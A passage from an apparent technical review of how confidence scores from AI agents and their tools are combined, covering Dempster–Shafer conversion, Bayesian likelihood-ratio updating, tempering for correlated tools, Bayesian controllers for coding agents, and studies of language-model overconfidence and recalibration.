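UMAR also converts probabilities to masses in an odd way. It calculates the entropy of each agent's probability $p$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for $p = 0.5$, and assigns that much mass to "don't know". It then divides the rest between high and low risk in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$. A calibrated probability of 0.10 has an entropy of 0.469, so the masses are 0.053 for high risk, 0.478 for low risk and 0.469 for "don't know". The final score is a pignistic probability, which adds half of the "don't know" mass to each side, so the 0.10 becomes 0.053 + 0.234, or about 0.29.

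The mistake is to treat a well-founded probability as partial ignorance. If 10% of similar companies later correct their accounts, an agent that says 0.10 knows the risk perfectly well. Combining three agents hides much of the distortion, because each combination shrinks the "don't know" mass:

| Probability from each agent | Score from one agent | Score from three that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
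| 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

This may explain how UMAR gets a low ECE anyway. In cross-validated predictions for the full sample, all three agents rated the risk low in 2,783 of the 3,200 firm-years, and combining three agents happens to give about the right score in such cases. Two agents at 0.10 would give a score of 0.17 and four would give 0.06, so a developer who added or removed an agent would have to recalibrate.

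UMAR sends a case to a person when the conflict between any two agents exceeds 0.3. Because the conversion moves so much mass to "don't know", even strong disagreement can stay below that threshold. If one agent gives a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.1, their conflict is only 0.23. The probabilities would have to be about 0.92 and 0.08 to trigger a review. Agreement is not much reassurance either, since 5.0% of the firm-years that all three agents rated low risk still led to a correction. Those roughly 139 cases were more than half of all the corrections in the data.

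The conversion also ignores the base rate. An agent with no information about a company should report the base rate of 8.2%, but UMAR's score for complete ignorance is 0.5, about six times as high.

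## Bayesian updating: treating each tool's output as evidence

UMAR ignores how common corrections are, and Bayesian updating begins with exactly that kind of number. Before any tool runs, a claim has a prior probability, usually the share of similar past cases in which it was true. Each tool's output then changes the claim's odds, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

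$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2$$

The likelihood ratio $LR$ of an output is the probability of that output if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the tools' ratios is correct if the tools err independently, both among genuine suppliers and among fraudulent ones.

If a tool moves the claim "this supplier is genuine" from even odds to 0.8, or 4 to 1, its likelihood ratio is 4. Two independent tools with that ratio make the odds 16 to 1, or 0.94. The same two reports lead elsewhere from a different prior:

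| Share of such suppliers that are genuine | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.993 |

The top row might describe senders that a fraud filter has already flagged, and the bottom row ordinary suppliers. The weakest-link and product rules have no term for this difference. Dempster's rule allows a developer to add a prior as one more source but does not require one.

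### From a stated confidence to a likelihood ratio

A tool's stated confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 only if the tool's prior was even odds. Suppose 90% of the suppliers its vendor used for calibration were genuine. With no evidence, the tool should give 0.9, so a result of 0.8 means that the evidence counted slightly against the supplier. It lowered the odds from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1, a ratio of 4/9. If two such tools are independent and both report 0.8, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 0.64, which is below either tool's confidence. If only 10% of the vendor's suppliers were genuine, the same 0.8 has a ratio of 36, and two such reports give 0.993 in that population. The top and bottom results in the table therefore change places, depending on whether the tool's 0.8 already includes the prior.

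The company can avoid this ambiguity by estimating the ratio from the tool's record. Suppose the tool has been tested on 100 senders known to be genuine and 100 known to be fraudulent. It returned "genuine" for 80 of the genuine senders (hits) and 20 of the fraudulent ones (false alarms), so the ratio for "genuine" is 0.80/0.20 = 4. The ratio for "not genuine" is 0.20/0.80, or 1/4. A second tool with 96 hits and 24 false alarms also has a ratio of 4 for "genuine", but its ratio for "not genuine" is 0.04/0.76, or 1/19, which makes that result much stronger evidence than the first tool's.

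A tool's accuracy alone isn't enough to work out these numbers. If 80% of senders are genuine, a tool that always returns "genuine" is 80% accurate, but its ratio is 1. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) found real tools like this. On several benchmarks, a syntax checker passed correct and incorrect programs at nearly the same rate. On one set of problems, a language model acting as a judge approved Claude Sonnet 4.5's incorrect programs more often than its correct ones, by 10 percentage points. That gap may partly be noise, but if it is real, the judge's approval should lower confidence in a program.

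Fraud is rare, so the false-alarm rate is often estimated from very few cases. If the company has caught five fraudulent senders and the tool flagged all five, the observed false-alarm rate is 0 and the ratio is infinite, so a single "genuine" result would make the claim certain. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* prevents this by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each count. With 80 hits out of 100, the ratio is then 5.6. This estimate is sensible but could still be far too high, because a tool that misses 45% of frauds has a ratio of only 1.8 and would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty.

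One advantage of likelihood ratios over stated confidences is that a company can use them in a department with a different fraud rate, as long as the frauds are of the same kind. The ratios are calculated from hit and false-alarm rates, which don't depend on how many suppliers are genuine.

### Two tools that read the same register

A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each fact to those it directly influences. For two independent tools, the node "supplier is genuine" has an arrow to each tool's report. If both tools read the same company register, that node instead has one arrow to the register entry, which has an arrow to each report. Someone who already knew the entry's contents would learn nothing more about the supplier from either report.

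If the tools copy the entry perfectly, the second report is certain to match the first whether the supplier is genuine or not, so its ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 0.80. If instead each tool independently misreads the entry 5% of the time, the entry itself must have a ratio of 5 for each tool to have a ratio of 4, assuming the entry is equally reliable for fraudulent and genuine suppliers. Two matching reports then have a combined ratio of 4.9, which gives a confidence of 0.83. The second report helps only because it makes it less likely that the first tool misread the entry. No number of additional tools could raise the odds above 5 to 1.

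A network can also represent both corroborating sources and required steps. If the invoice's 0.90 for the supplier match is the prior, and two independent tools each support the match with a likelihood ratio of 4, confidence in the match rises to 0.993. Confidence in the payment reaches only 0.95 × 0.993 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.747, just short of the company's threshold. Further supplier checks could add almost nothing, because most of the remaining doubt is about the contract terms.

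Lin and colleagues describe a network of this kind that Donaldson and colleagues made for an agent that searches documents. Hidden nodes represent whether the planner, the evaluator and the generator each did their job correctly. The evidence includes the agent's ratings of its own work and the disagreement among repeated answers. The network gives the probability that the whole trajectory failed and the probability that each stage was at fault, so an overseer would know where to look first. But in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026) note that this work reported limits in calibration, and that a project on multi-agent workflows had trouble representing repeated revisions. The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so every revision needs its own set of nodes.

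### Tempering the combined ratio

A developer can draw the network only if they know that the tools share a register. One who only suspects some overlap can use tempering, which raises the combined ratio to a power below 1. For the two tools, 16 to the power 0.75 is 8, so confidence is 0.89 instead of 0.94. A power of 0.5 gives a ratio of 4 and a confidence of 0.80, as if the second report were a copy of the first. The register with a 5% misreading rate needs a power of about 0.58. Tempering weakens the evidence but not the prior, so with a prior of 0.1, a power of 0.75 gives a confidence of 0.47.

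Vazhentsev and colleagues work out how much tempering a given overlap requires. In their idealised model, $K$ signals follow normal distributions, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$ among successes and among failures. Treating the signals as independent then makes the logarithm of the combined ratio too large by a factor of $1+(K-1)\rho$, so the right power is:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

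For two signals, 0.75 is right when the correlation is 1/3. For ten signals with the same correlation, the right power is 0.25. If each has a ratio of 4, untempered multiplication gives odds of about a million to one. A power of 0.75 still gives 33,000 to one, while the correct odds are 32 to one. However many signals the agent collects at this correlation, they are never worth more than three independent ones. A developer who tunes the power on two tools and later adds eight more must therefore tune it again. (Yes-or-no reports don't follow normal distributions, so for the supplier tools the formula is only a guide.)

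Vazhentsev and colleagues also prove that no single rescaling and shift can correct histories of different lengths in this model. Their most elaborate method still uses a single rescaling and shift, and in their tests it performed about as well as a correction that varies with length.

### The case for a Bayesian controller

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for using this kind of updating to run AI agents. They think the layer that directs models and tools should be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but the language models themselves need not be. A language model's probabilities concern the next piece of text. They can be split between two wordings of the same answer even when the answer itself is not in doubt, and the model can produce fluent, confident text while the task is going wrong. Its predictions also break rules of Bayesian reasoning. For example,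 they can depend on the order of examples when that order carries no information. A separate controller can avoid these problems by tracking one fact that matters, such as whether the task will succeed.

Their main example is an assistant that writes a Python function. They give no figures, so the numbers in these steps are only illustrations:

1. The controller starts with the share of similar past programs that passed all their tests, say 0.40.
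2. It chooses which agent to call: one that writes code, one that retrieves examples, a safety checker or a test runner. Each call has a known cost.
3. The safety checker returns a clean report. A statistical model, fitted to past reports and outcomes, gives programs with such a report a 0.60 chance of passing.
4. The controller divides out the prior. For passing, 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and for failing, 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, so the likelihood ratio is 2.25.
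5. It tempers the ratio by a power that reflects how far it trusts the checker. A power of 0.5 gives 1.5, which moves the odds from 2 to 3 up to even. The new belief is 0.50.
6. It makes another call only if the expected improvement is worth more than the call costs. Otherwise it returns the code, gives up or asks a person.

Step 4 solves the problem of a confidence that already includes the prior. Step 5 is less convincing. One way Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting the power is to add up each agent's log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened, and trust agents with higher totals less. But the total grows with every call, so an accurate checker with an average loss of 0.3 over 100 calls has a total of 30 and gets less trust than a worse one with an average of 0.6 over 10 calls, whose total is 6. Using the average loss would fix this, but it would not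 account for shared sources, since two tools with equally good records get equal powers whether or not they read the same register. Tuning the powers on past tasks, which the paper also allows, would account for some of that overlap.

Some researchers would prefer to make the language model itself Bayesian. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that such efforts have not yet produced a breakthrough in training large models, and that even with a Bayesian model, someone would still have to decide which calls are worth making. Others think that a capable model can direct the work through prompting alone. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that prompting works well on short or low-stakes tasks, but argue that explicit beliefs become more important as tasks get longer and evidence overlaps more. They offer no experiment to support this, and the claim gets harder to defend as models get better at managing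 long tasks.

Another objection is that methods such as reinforcement learning can act well under uncertainty without storing explicit beliefs. The reply is that explicit beliefs make it easier to judge whether more information is worth getting and when to involve a person. This is a good reason for an overseer to prefer them, because a company can compare stated beliefs with outcomes, while a policy that only sends some invoices to a person gives no probability to check.

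Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that the controller needs a model of how each agent's messages relate to the truth, and that free text makes this observation model hard to specify and easy to get wrong. The model can also go out of date when the tasks change. They also acknowledge the worry that the controller only moves the difficulty from the language model to the observation model. Repeated calls to one language model, or calls to several with similar training, can make the controller overconfident. They propose recalibrating against outcomes, tempering the evidence and handing over to a person when the controller's belief is fragile. But they list pooling evidence from overlapping sources as an open research problem, so their proposal doesn't yet solve double counting.

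### Controllers in tests

*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* builds such a controller and tests it with six language models on nine programming benchmarks. The controller tracks the probability that the current program is correct. It can consult a lightweight critic (a syntax checker, a set of public tests or a language-model judge), have the program rewritten, run full verification, or stop. A verified correct program earns 100 points. If verification deducts 90 points, it raises the expected score only when the probability that the program is correct is above 0.90.

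Rewriting changes the program, so the controller must update its belief after each rewrite, even without new evidence. If its belief that the program is correct is 0.80, and rewriting breaks 10% of correct programs and repairs 15% of incorrect ones, the new belief is (0.80 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.15) = 0.75.

One version of the controller looks a single step ahead, and the other plans over three. The table gives their scores relative to verifying every program, in points per task. Each range covers several combinations of model and benchmark:

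| Benchmarks | Cost of verification | One step ahead | Three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairs to real software) | 90 | +43.3 to +74.8 | the same |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 5 | −18.8 to +2.8 | −2.6 to +4.0 |
| MBPP+ and HumanEval+ (short functions) | 5 | 0 | less than 1 |

The large gains on SWE-bench are less impressive than they look, because a rule of never verifying would have done about as well, and the comparison did not include one. A controller that stops at once scores 0, since it uses no resources and delivers nothing. On the Lite version of the benchmark, 21.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts were correct, so verifying all of them loses about 68.6 points per task. Stopping at once would therefore gain about 68.6 points, close to the reported gain of 67.3. The controllers seem to have correctly avoided verification that would have lowered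 their scores. The other SWE-bench results fit the same explanation, with some scatter.

When verification used few resources, the planning version gained a little and the one-step version often lost. A simpler rule was to run the public tests and verify only the programs that passed. It often did as well or better where the public tests predicted the hidden test results well. The paper concludes that Bayesian control is most useful when verification uses many resources and the critics are informative but imperfect.

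The belief also worked as a confidence score for an agent that the controller did not direct. The paper measured this by the prediction rejection ratio, which is higher when discarding the least confident answers leaves better ones behind, up to a maximum of 1:

| Score | Medium problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian belief | 0.820 | 0.911 | 0.866 |
| Probability the model gave its own code | 0.789 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
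| Share of tool checks passed | 0.842 | 0.747 | 0.795 |

The simple share of passed checks was slightly better on medium problems and much worse on hard ones. The full benchmarks have only 207 medium and 102 hard problems, and the test used a held-out part of each, so these differences are uncertain.

Vazhentsev and colleagues extend the scoring method to 15 environments and 80 combinations of benchmark, model and surrounding software. They fit the ratios to final outcomes, so the penalty for a failed check depends on how past trajectories with that failure ended, including those that recovered. Their basic Bayesian score ranked outcomes best on average in coding and retrieval, and the more elaborate one did so in interactive tasks. Ratios learned in one environment mostly worked in others of the same kind. They did not transfer between household tasks and software engineering on their own,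 but 10 to 15 labelled trajectories from the new environment were enough to beat the raw uncertainty scores. The evaluation focuses on ranking, so it doesn't show whether the beliefs are calibrated. Two of the position's signatories, Papamarkou and Shelmanov, also worked on both of these studies, so tests by sceptics would be valuable.

A different design stops the language model from doing the updating at all. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, keep the probabilities in a separate program and show the model only the current ones, not the history of actions and observations. One test is the Tiger problem, in which an agent must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one, and can first listen for clues that are sometimes wrong. The design improved the agent's results, calibration and consistency there and in a simulated cyberattack. But the engine knew in advance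 how reliable each observation was, and for a company's tools that is the hard part. (An earlier version of the paper's algorithm left out the update for changes in the world, such as a rewritten program, which shows how easy that step is to forget.)

### Who supplies the numbers

The calculation takes very little time. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) reports about 66 microseconds per step for a controller that handles telecom support. Obtaining the inputs is harder. When data are scarce, the paper starts with a language model's estimate and counts it as a fixed number of past cases. If the model's estimate of the false-alarm rate is 30% and counts as 10 cases, then 4 false alarms in 40 real cases lower the estimate to 14%.

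In Qiu, Luo and colleagues' *ANCHOR*, good probability estimates improved results far more than a detailed model of dependence did. The system uses a language model to list the factors that bear on a question and estimate their probabilities. It then averages the results of two models, one that treats the factors as independent given the answer and a Bayesian network that allows for shared causes. On a set of commonsense comparisons, the full system had an F1 score (a measure of correct choices with a maximum of 1) of 0.572. Removing the network lowered the score by 0.014, while removing the language model's probability estimates lowered it by 0.137. The first drop was smaller partly because the other model remained in place, and F1 doesn't measure calibration.

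Some systems invent the likelihood ratios. *Theorem-of-Thought* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives each link between two reasoning steps a trust score: 0.95 if the first step implies the second, 0.60 if it is neutral and 0.10 if they conflict. Its "Bayesian" update starts from even odds and multiplies them by 19, 1.5 or 1/9 accordingly. A chain without conflicts therefore becomes more certain as it gets longer, and ten neutral links raise confidence to 0.98. This treats steps that must all hold as if they were separate sources corroborating the conclusion. When several earlier steps do support the same conclusion, the system averages them as if they were alternatives, so agreement adds nothing. The system often chose better answers than its rivals, but that requires only a useful ranking of three candidate arguments, not correct probabilities.

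Dependence between tools is the hardest input to estimate from past outcomes, because the company needs cases in which both tools were wrong. Records of where evidence came from can help. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents, calls for grouping evidence by origin and marking known dependence. That would show when two tools read the same register, but probably not when two language models make the same mistakes because of similar training.

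Errors in the ratios compound with each tool, while an error in the prior stays the same size. If the company assumes that 90% of suppliers are genuine when only half are, its odds are nine times too high however many tools it consults. If it assumes a false-alarm rate of 20% when the real one is 40%, it uses a ratio of 4 for each tool when the correct ratio is 2, and the error in its odds doubles with every tool. Starting from even odds, after two reports that a supplier is genuine, the company puts the probability that the supplier is genuine at 0.94 when it should be 0.80. After five such reports, it expects about 1 in 1,000 of these suppliers to be fraudulent, when the real figure is 1 in 33. A company that can afford to investigate only a few hundred past cases should therefore make sure that plenty of them are frauds, since it needs frauds to estimate the false-alarm rate.

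## How reliable the step confidences are

A company can measure its tools' false-alarm rates by investigating past cases. Most step confidences have no such measurements to support them, because they come from the same language model that took the step. Their errors carry over into the result of every combination rule.

Step confidences usually come from one of three sources. The agent can state its confidence, for example by writing "95%" next to an amount it has read. A developer can calculate it from token probabilities, the probabilities the model gave to each word or part of a word as it wrote. Or the developer can run the step several times and count how often the answers agree, so eight matching readings out of ten give 0.8. Token probabilities can be low only because the model splits probability among several wordings of the same answer. Repeated samples measure only consistency,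 so a smudged 3 that the model always reads as an 8 gets a confidence of 1. Sampling is also slow, since ten samples at each of 50 steps take 500 runs. And an agent can't safely repeat a step that sends a message or deletes a file.

Task difficulty seems to affect calibration more than the choice between stated confidence and token probabilities. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, agents' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.121 on short factual questions, 0.454 on graduate-level science questions and 0.656 on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. Token probabilities from the last step had ECEs of 0.101, 0.424 and 0.686. Models may contain better information than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that it is almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated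 confidence.

### Confidence in finished work

Recent models differ a lot in how far their confidence exceeds their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, three times each. The task resembles the invoice agent's because an answer might depend on a mandate, a clause inside it and a figure in a monthly report. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence above 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. When Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a confidence of 90% or more, its average confidence was within five points of its accuracy, but when its confidence was in the 80s, only 65% of its answers were right. The true gaps are probably smaller, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their wording.

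The gap was far larger on open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates for the 87 valid problems averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved three of the eight problems it rated in the 80s and two of the 42 it rated in the 50s.

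Some of that gap comes from how the list was made. Selecting problems that a model rates above 50% favors those where its confidence is too high, so the gap on randomly chosen problems would probably be smaller. The company's 0.75 threshold likewise favors invoices whose confidence is too high, so even a score that is unbiased across all invoices can be overconfident among those the company pays automatically.

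Not all models are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident in all four categories. Its Brier score was 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. These results are for single questions and may not hold for an agent's confidence in a long piece of work.

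Software repair is closer to that case. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult repairs and then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each finished repair was to be correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
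| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished work did not help the second agent tell good repairs from bad ones. For all three models, estimates made before any code was written ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after the repair was finished, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before and 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after. None of these differences is significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair raises the reviewing agent's confidence, whereas an agent with only the task description has to consider what could go wrong.

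### Search tools and code tools

Many of an agent's steps use tools, and the kind of tool can affect confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared evidence tools, such as web search, with verification tools, such as a program that runs code. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools it learned about only from its prompt, and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in using them. The table gives average confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions, so lower is better:

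| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often crashes, which signals an error to the agent. A search nearly always returns something, and the agent seems to gain confidence from having searched, even when the results don't answer the question.

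This explanation is plausible, but the experiment used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the difference in subject may explain some of the contrast. Even after the improvement, the code agent's confidence in its wrong answers was almost 0.9. The measure also leaves out correct answers, which were much more common with search. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training. If the model's confidence without search was about 0.88 throughout, the overall gap between its confidence and accuracy was about 0.72, while the trained search agent's ECE was 0.53. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives a gap of 0.67 without search, compared with an ECE of 0.70 with it. So search made wrong answers harder to spot, but it didn't clearly make the agent more overconfident overall.

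To improve calibration, Xuan and colleagues reward the agent for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. One version of the reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$R = c - \lambda(q-c)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 if the agent gives them a confidence of 0. An agent can therefore avoid penalties by answering badly and admitting it. The 3B model's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.091 under this reward, but its accuracy fell to 22.3%. Their preferred reward keeps correct and wrong answers apart:

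$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer now always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the agent does best by stating its true chance of being right, and the new reward is a rescaled Brier reward with a smaller $\lambda$. With both weights at 0.5, for example, it is exactly 1.5 times the Brier reward with $\lambda = 1/3$. The two rewards performed similarly in the tests, with ECEs of 0.303 and 0.307 for the 3B model on Natural Questions and no loss of accuracy. Both errors are much better than 0.53 but still poor. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

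### Confidence during a trajectory

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, in up to six steps. Two other models did ALFWorld household tasks in up to 50 steps. Lin and colleagues compared each forecast with the final outcome and calculated one ECE over all steps of all trajectories. They also calculated the ECE of a baseline that used only the step number and how often past trajectories that reached that step went on to succeed.

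| Model and task | ECE, stated | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts well in ALFWorld because successful attempts finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit. Llama's forecasts there had an AUROC of 0.293, so its failures usually got higher forecasts than its successes. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved more HotpotQA questions than Qwen but had an ECE of 0.248, about twice Qwen's. Its forecasts did rank outcomes better than the step number, which was no better than guessing on such short tasks. Whether an agent's own forecast adds anything therefore depends on the task, and a company can easily find out by testing it against the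 step number.

A single ECE for all steps can also hide large errors. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, where a positive gap means overconfidence:

| Step | Trajectories | Stated | Actual | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
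| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 | +0.41 |

The agent starts underconfident and ends very overconfident. Few trajectories reach the later steps, so they barely affect the overall ECE of 0.125, but they are the ones where a warning is most needed. All four models became more overconfident in later steps. In ALFWorld, Qwen's gap went from −0.12 over the first ten steps to +0.42 over the last ten, and Llama's went from +0.30 to +0.83.

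By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.5 judged unfinished software repairs, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true rate of 27%. The estimates fell for successes and failures alike, so the drop barely helped predict which repairs would fail. In reviews of the finished repairs, the average estimate was 61%.

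The agents in ALFWorld also stated their confidence in each action, and this was too *low*. Under the most lenient definition of a correct step, average confidence was 0.1 to 0.3 below the share of correct steps, depending on the model and the stage of the task. Yet at the first wrong step of a trajectory, confidence in the action averaged about 0.85, no lower than usual. An overseer looking for the step with the lowest confidence would often have missed the first error.

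### Judging each step or the whole answer

An evaluator can also score the whole answer at once. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared the two approaches on conversations with an average of 13.5 questions and on school mathematics problems with about five steps. Their step-by-step method flags the whole response if any step looks wrong, which is a weakest-link rule. (Their formula takes the minimum of the steps' error probabilities, but the rule they describe needs the maximum.) The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors:

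| Evaluator | Conversations: whole | Conversations: by step | Mathematics: whole | Mathematics: by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.502 | 0.624 | 0.556 | 0.546 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.548 | 0.665 | 0.880 | 0.670 |
| Score from token probabilities | 0.523 | 0.849 | 0.649 | 0.395 |
| Model trained to score | 0.689 | 0.952 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

On conversations, every evaluator did better scoring each step than scoring the whole conversation at once. The agent answered 81.2% of the questions correctly but got only 16.1% of conversations entirely right. A conversation with any mistakes therefore has about three on average, and an evaluator scoring the whole conversation has to find them among about ten correct answers. Part of the advantage of scoring by step may come from length, because longer conversations contain more errors and also give a step-by-step score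 more chances to flag the conversation.

Results on mathematics were mixed. GPT-4.1-mini did much better when it scored the whole solution, perhaps because it could solve the problem and compare results. The token-probability score fell below 0.5 when applied step by step, which Mavi and colleagues attribute to the calculator outputs inserted into each step. Step-by-step scoring was better at finding bad reasoning behind a correct answer, which occurred in 60 of 879 solutions. The trained model caught 60% of these when scoring by step and 37% when scoring the whole solution. Scoring by step looks like the better choice for invoices, where the total can be correct even if the supplier is wrong, provided the company trains the scorer on its own records. The agent's stated confidence was close to guessing in three of the four columns.

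### What inflated confidences do to each rule

Suppose a task has ten independent required steps, and the agent gives each a confidence of 0.95 although each succeeds only 90% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 35% of the time.

| Rule | With the stated 0.95 | With the true 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Product, Dempster–Shafer belief, Bayesian updating | 0.60 | 0.35 |
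| Sum of doubts | 0.50 | 0 |

Inflating the step confidences barely changes the minimum, which is far too high with or without inflation. The product changes much more but is still closer to the true rate. The sum of doubts fails most seriously, because it is supposed to give a guaranteed floor, but here that floor is 0.50, which is above the true rate. The ceiling fails in the same way when the lowest stated confidence is above the weakest step's true success rate.

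The product's error is largest for tasks of medium length. At these rates, it peaks at 13 or 14 steps, where the product is about 0.5 and the true probability is about 0.25. With 50 steps, the product is 0.08 and the true probability is 0.005, so an overseer would reject the result either way.

Much of the error in a combined confidence can come from the step confidences themselves. In Lin and colleagues' chains of four questions, average stated confidence per question was between 0.90 and 0.98, while accuracy was between 73% and 79%. For mathematics questions asked in one conversation, this overconfidence raised the product of the four confidences by 0.47, while ignoring dependence between the steps lowered it by only 0.05.

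Inflation also does harm when it is uneven. Suppose the invoice agent checks the supplier by web search and reports 0.90 confidence in the match when it should report 0.70. The minimum stays at 0.80, so the overseer looks at the contract terms, although the supplier match is the weakest step. The product stays at 0.677 when it should be 0.53.

When sources corroborate each other, inflated confidences make the remaining doubt too small. If two independent tools each give 0.95 but are right 90% of the time, Bayesian updating from even odds leaves a doubt of 1 in 362 instead of 1 in 82. With ten tools, the doubt is too small by a factor of more than 1,700. Dempster's rule has the same problem. Taking the minimum gives 0.95 for two tools, which is below the correct figure of 0.988 even though the inputs are inflated.

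Tools built on language models are also unlikely to make independent errors. Sánchez found that six models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional correction of the grading. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted the outcomes of repairs in advance. All three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

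### What recalibration can repair

A company with labelled outcomes can replace each stated confidence with the past success rate of steps given that confidence. In the ten-step example, this changes 0.95 to 0.90 and lowers the product to the correct 0.35. In the mathematics chains, it would lower the product from 0.84 to about 0.37, close to the true 0.42. When steps are overconfident, this correction probably helps more than any refinement of the combination rule.

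The correction still doesn't calibrate the total, because calibrated steps can fail together or separately, as the coin example showed. It is also an average over different situations. If the agent gives clean and poor scans the same confidence of 0.95, both become 0.90, which is too low for the clean scans and too high for the poor ones. The last column of the HotpotQA table shows a similar problem with forecasts. Using one correction for all steps reduced the overall ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gap at step 6 grew from 0.32 to 0.41.

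Small errors that remain after recalibration also compound. A gap of 0.01 per step would count as excellent calibration, but over 50 independent steps it lowers the combined confidence from 0.61 (at 0.99 each) to 0.36 (at 0.98 each).

Recalibration also cannot add information about which cases will fail, because the usual methods preserve the order of the scores. For Llama in ALFWorld, it reduced the ECE from 0.650 to almost zero by giving nearly every step a forecast of about 11%. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar result for GPT-5.2-Codex. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, while fitting a simple curve to past outcomes lowered it to 0.01. But the original estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the corrected ones give an overseer little help in choosing which repairs to check.

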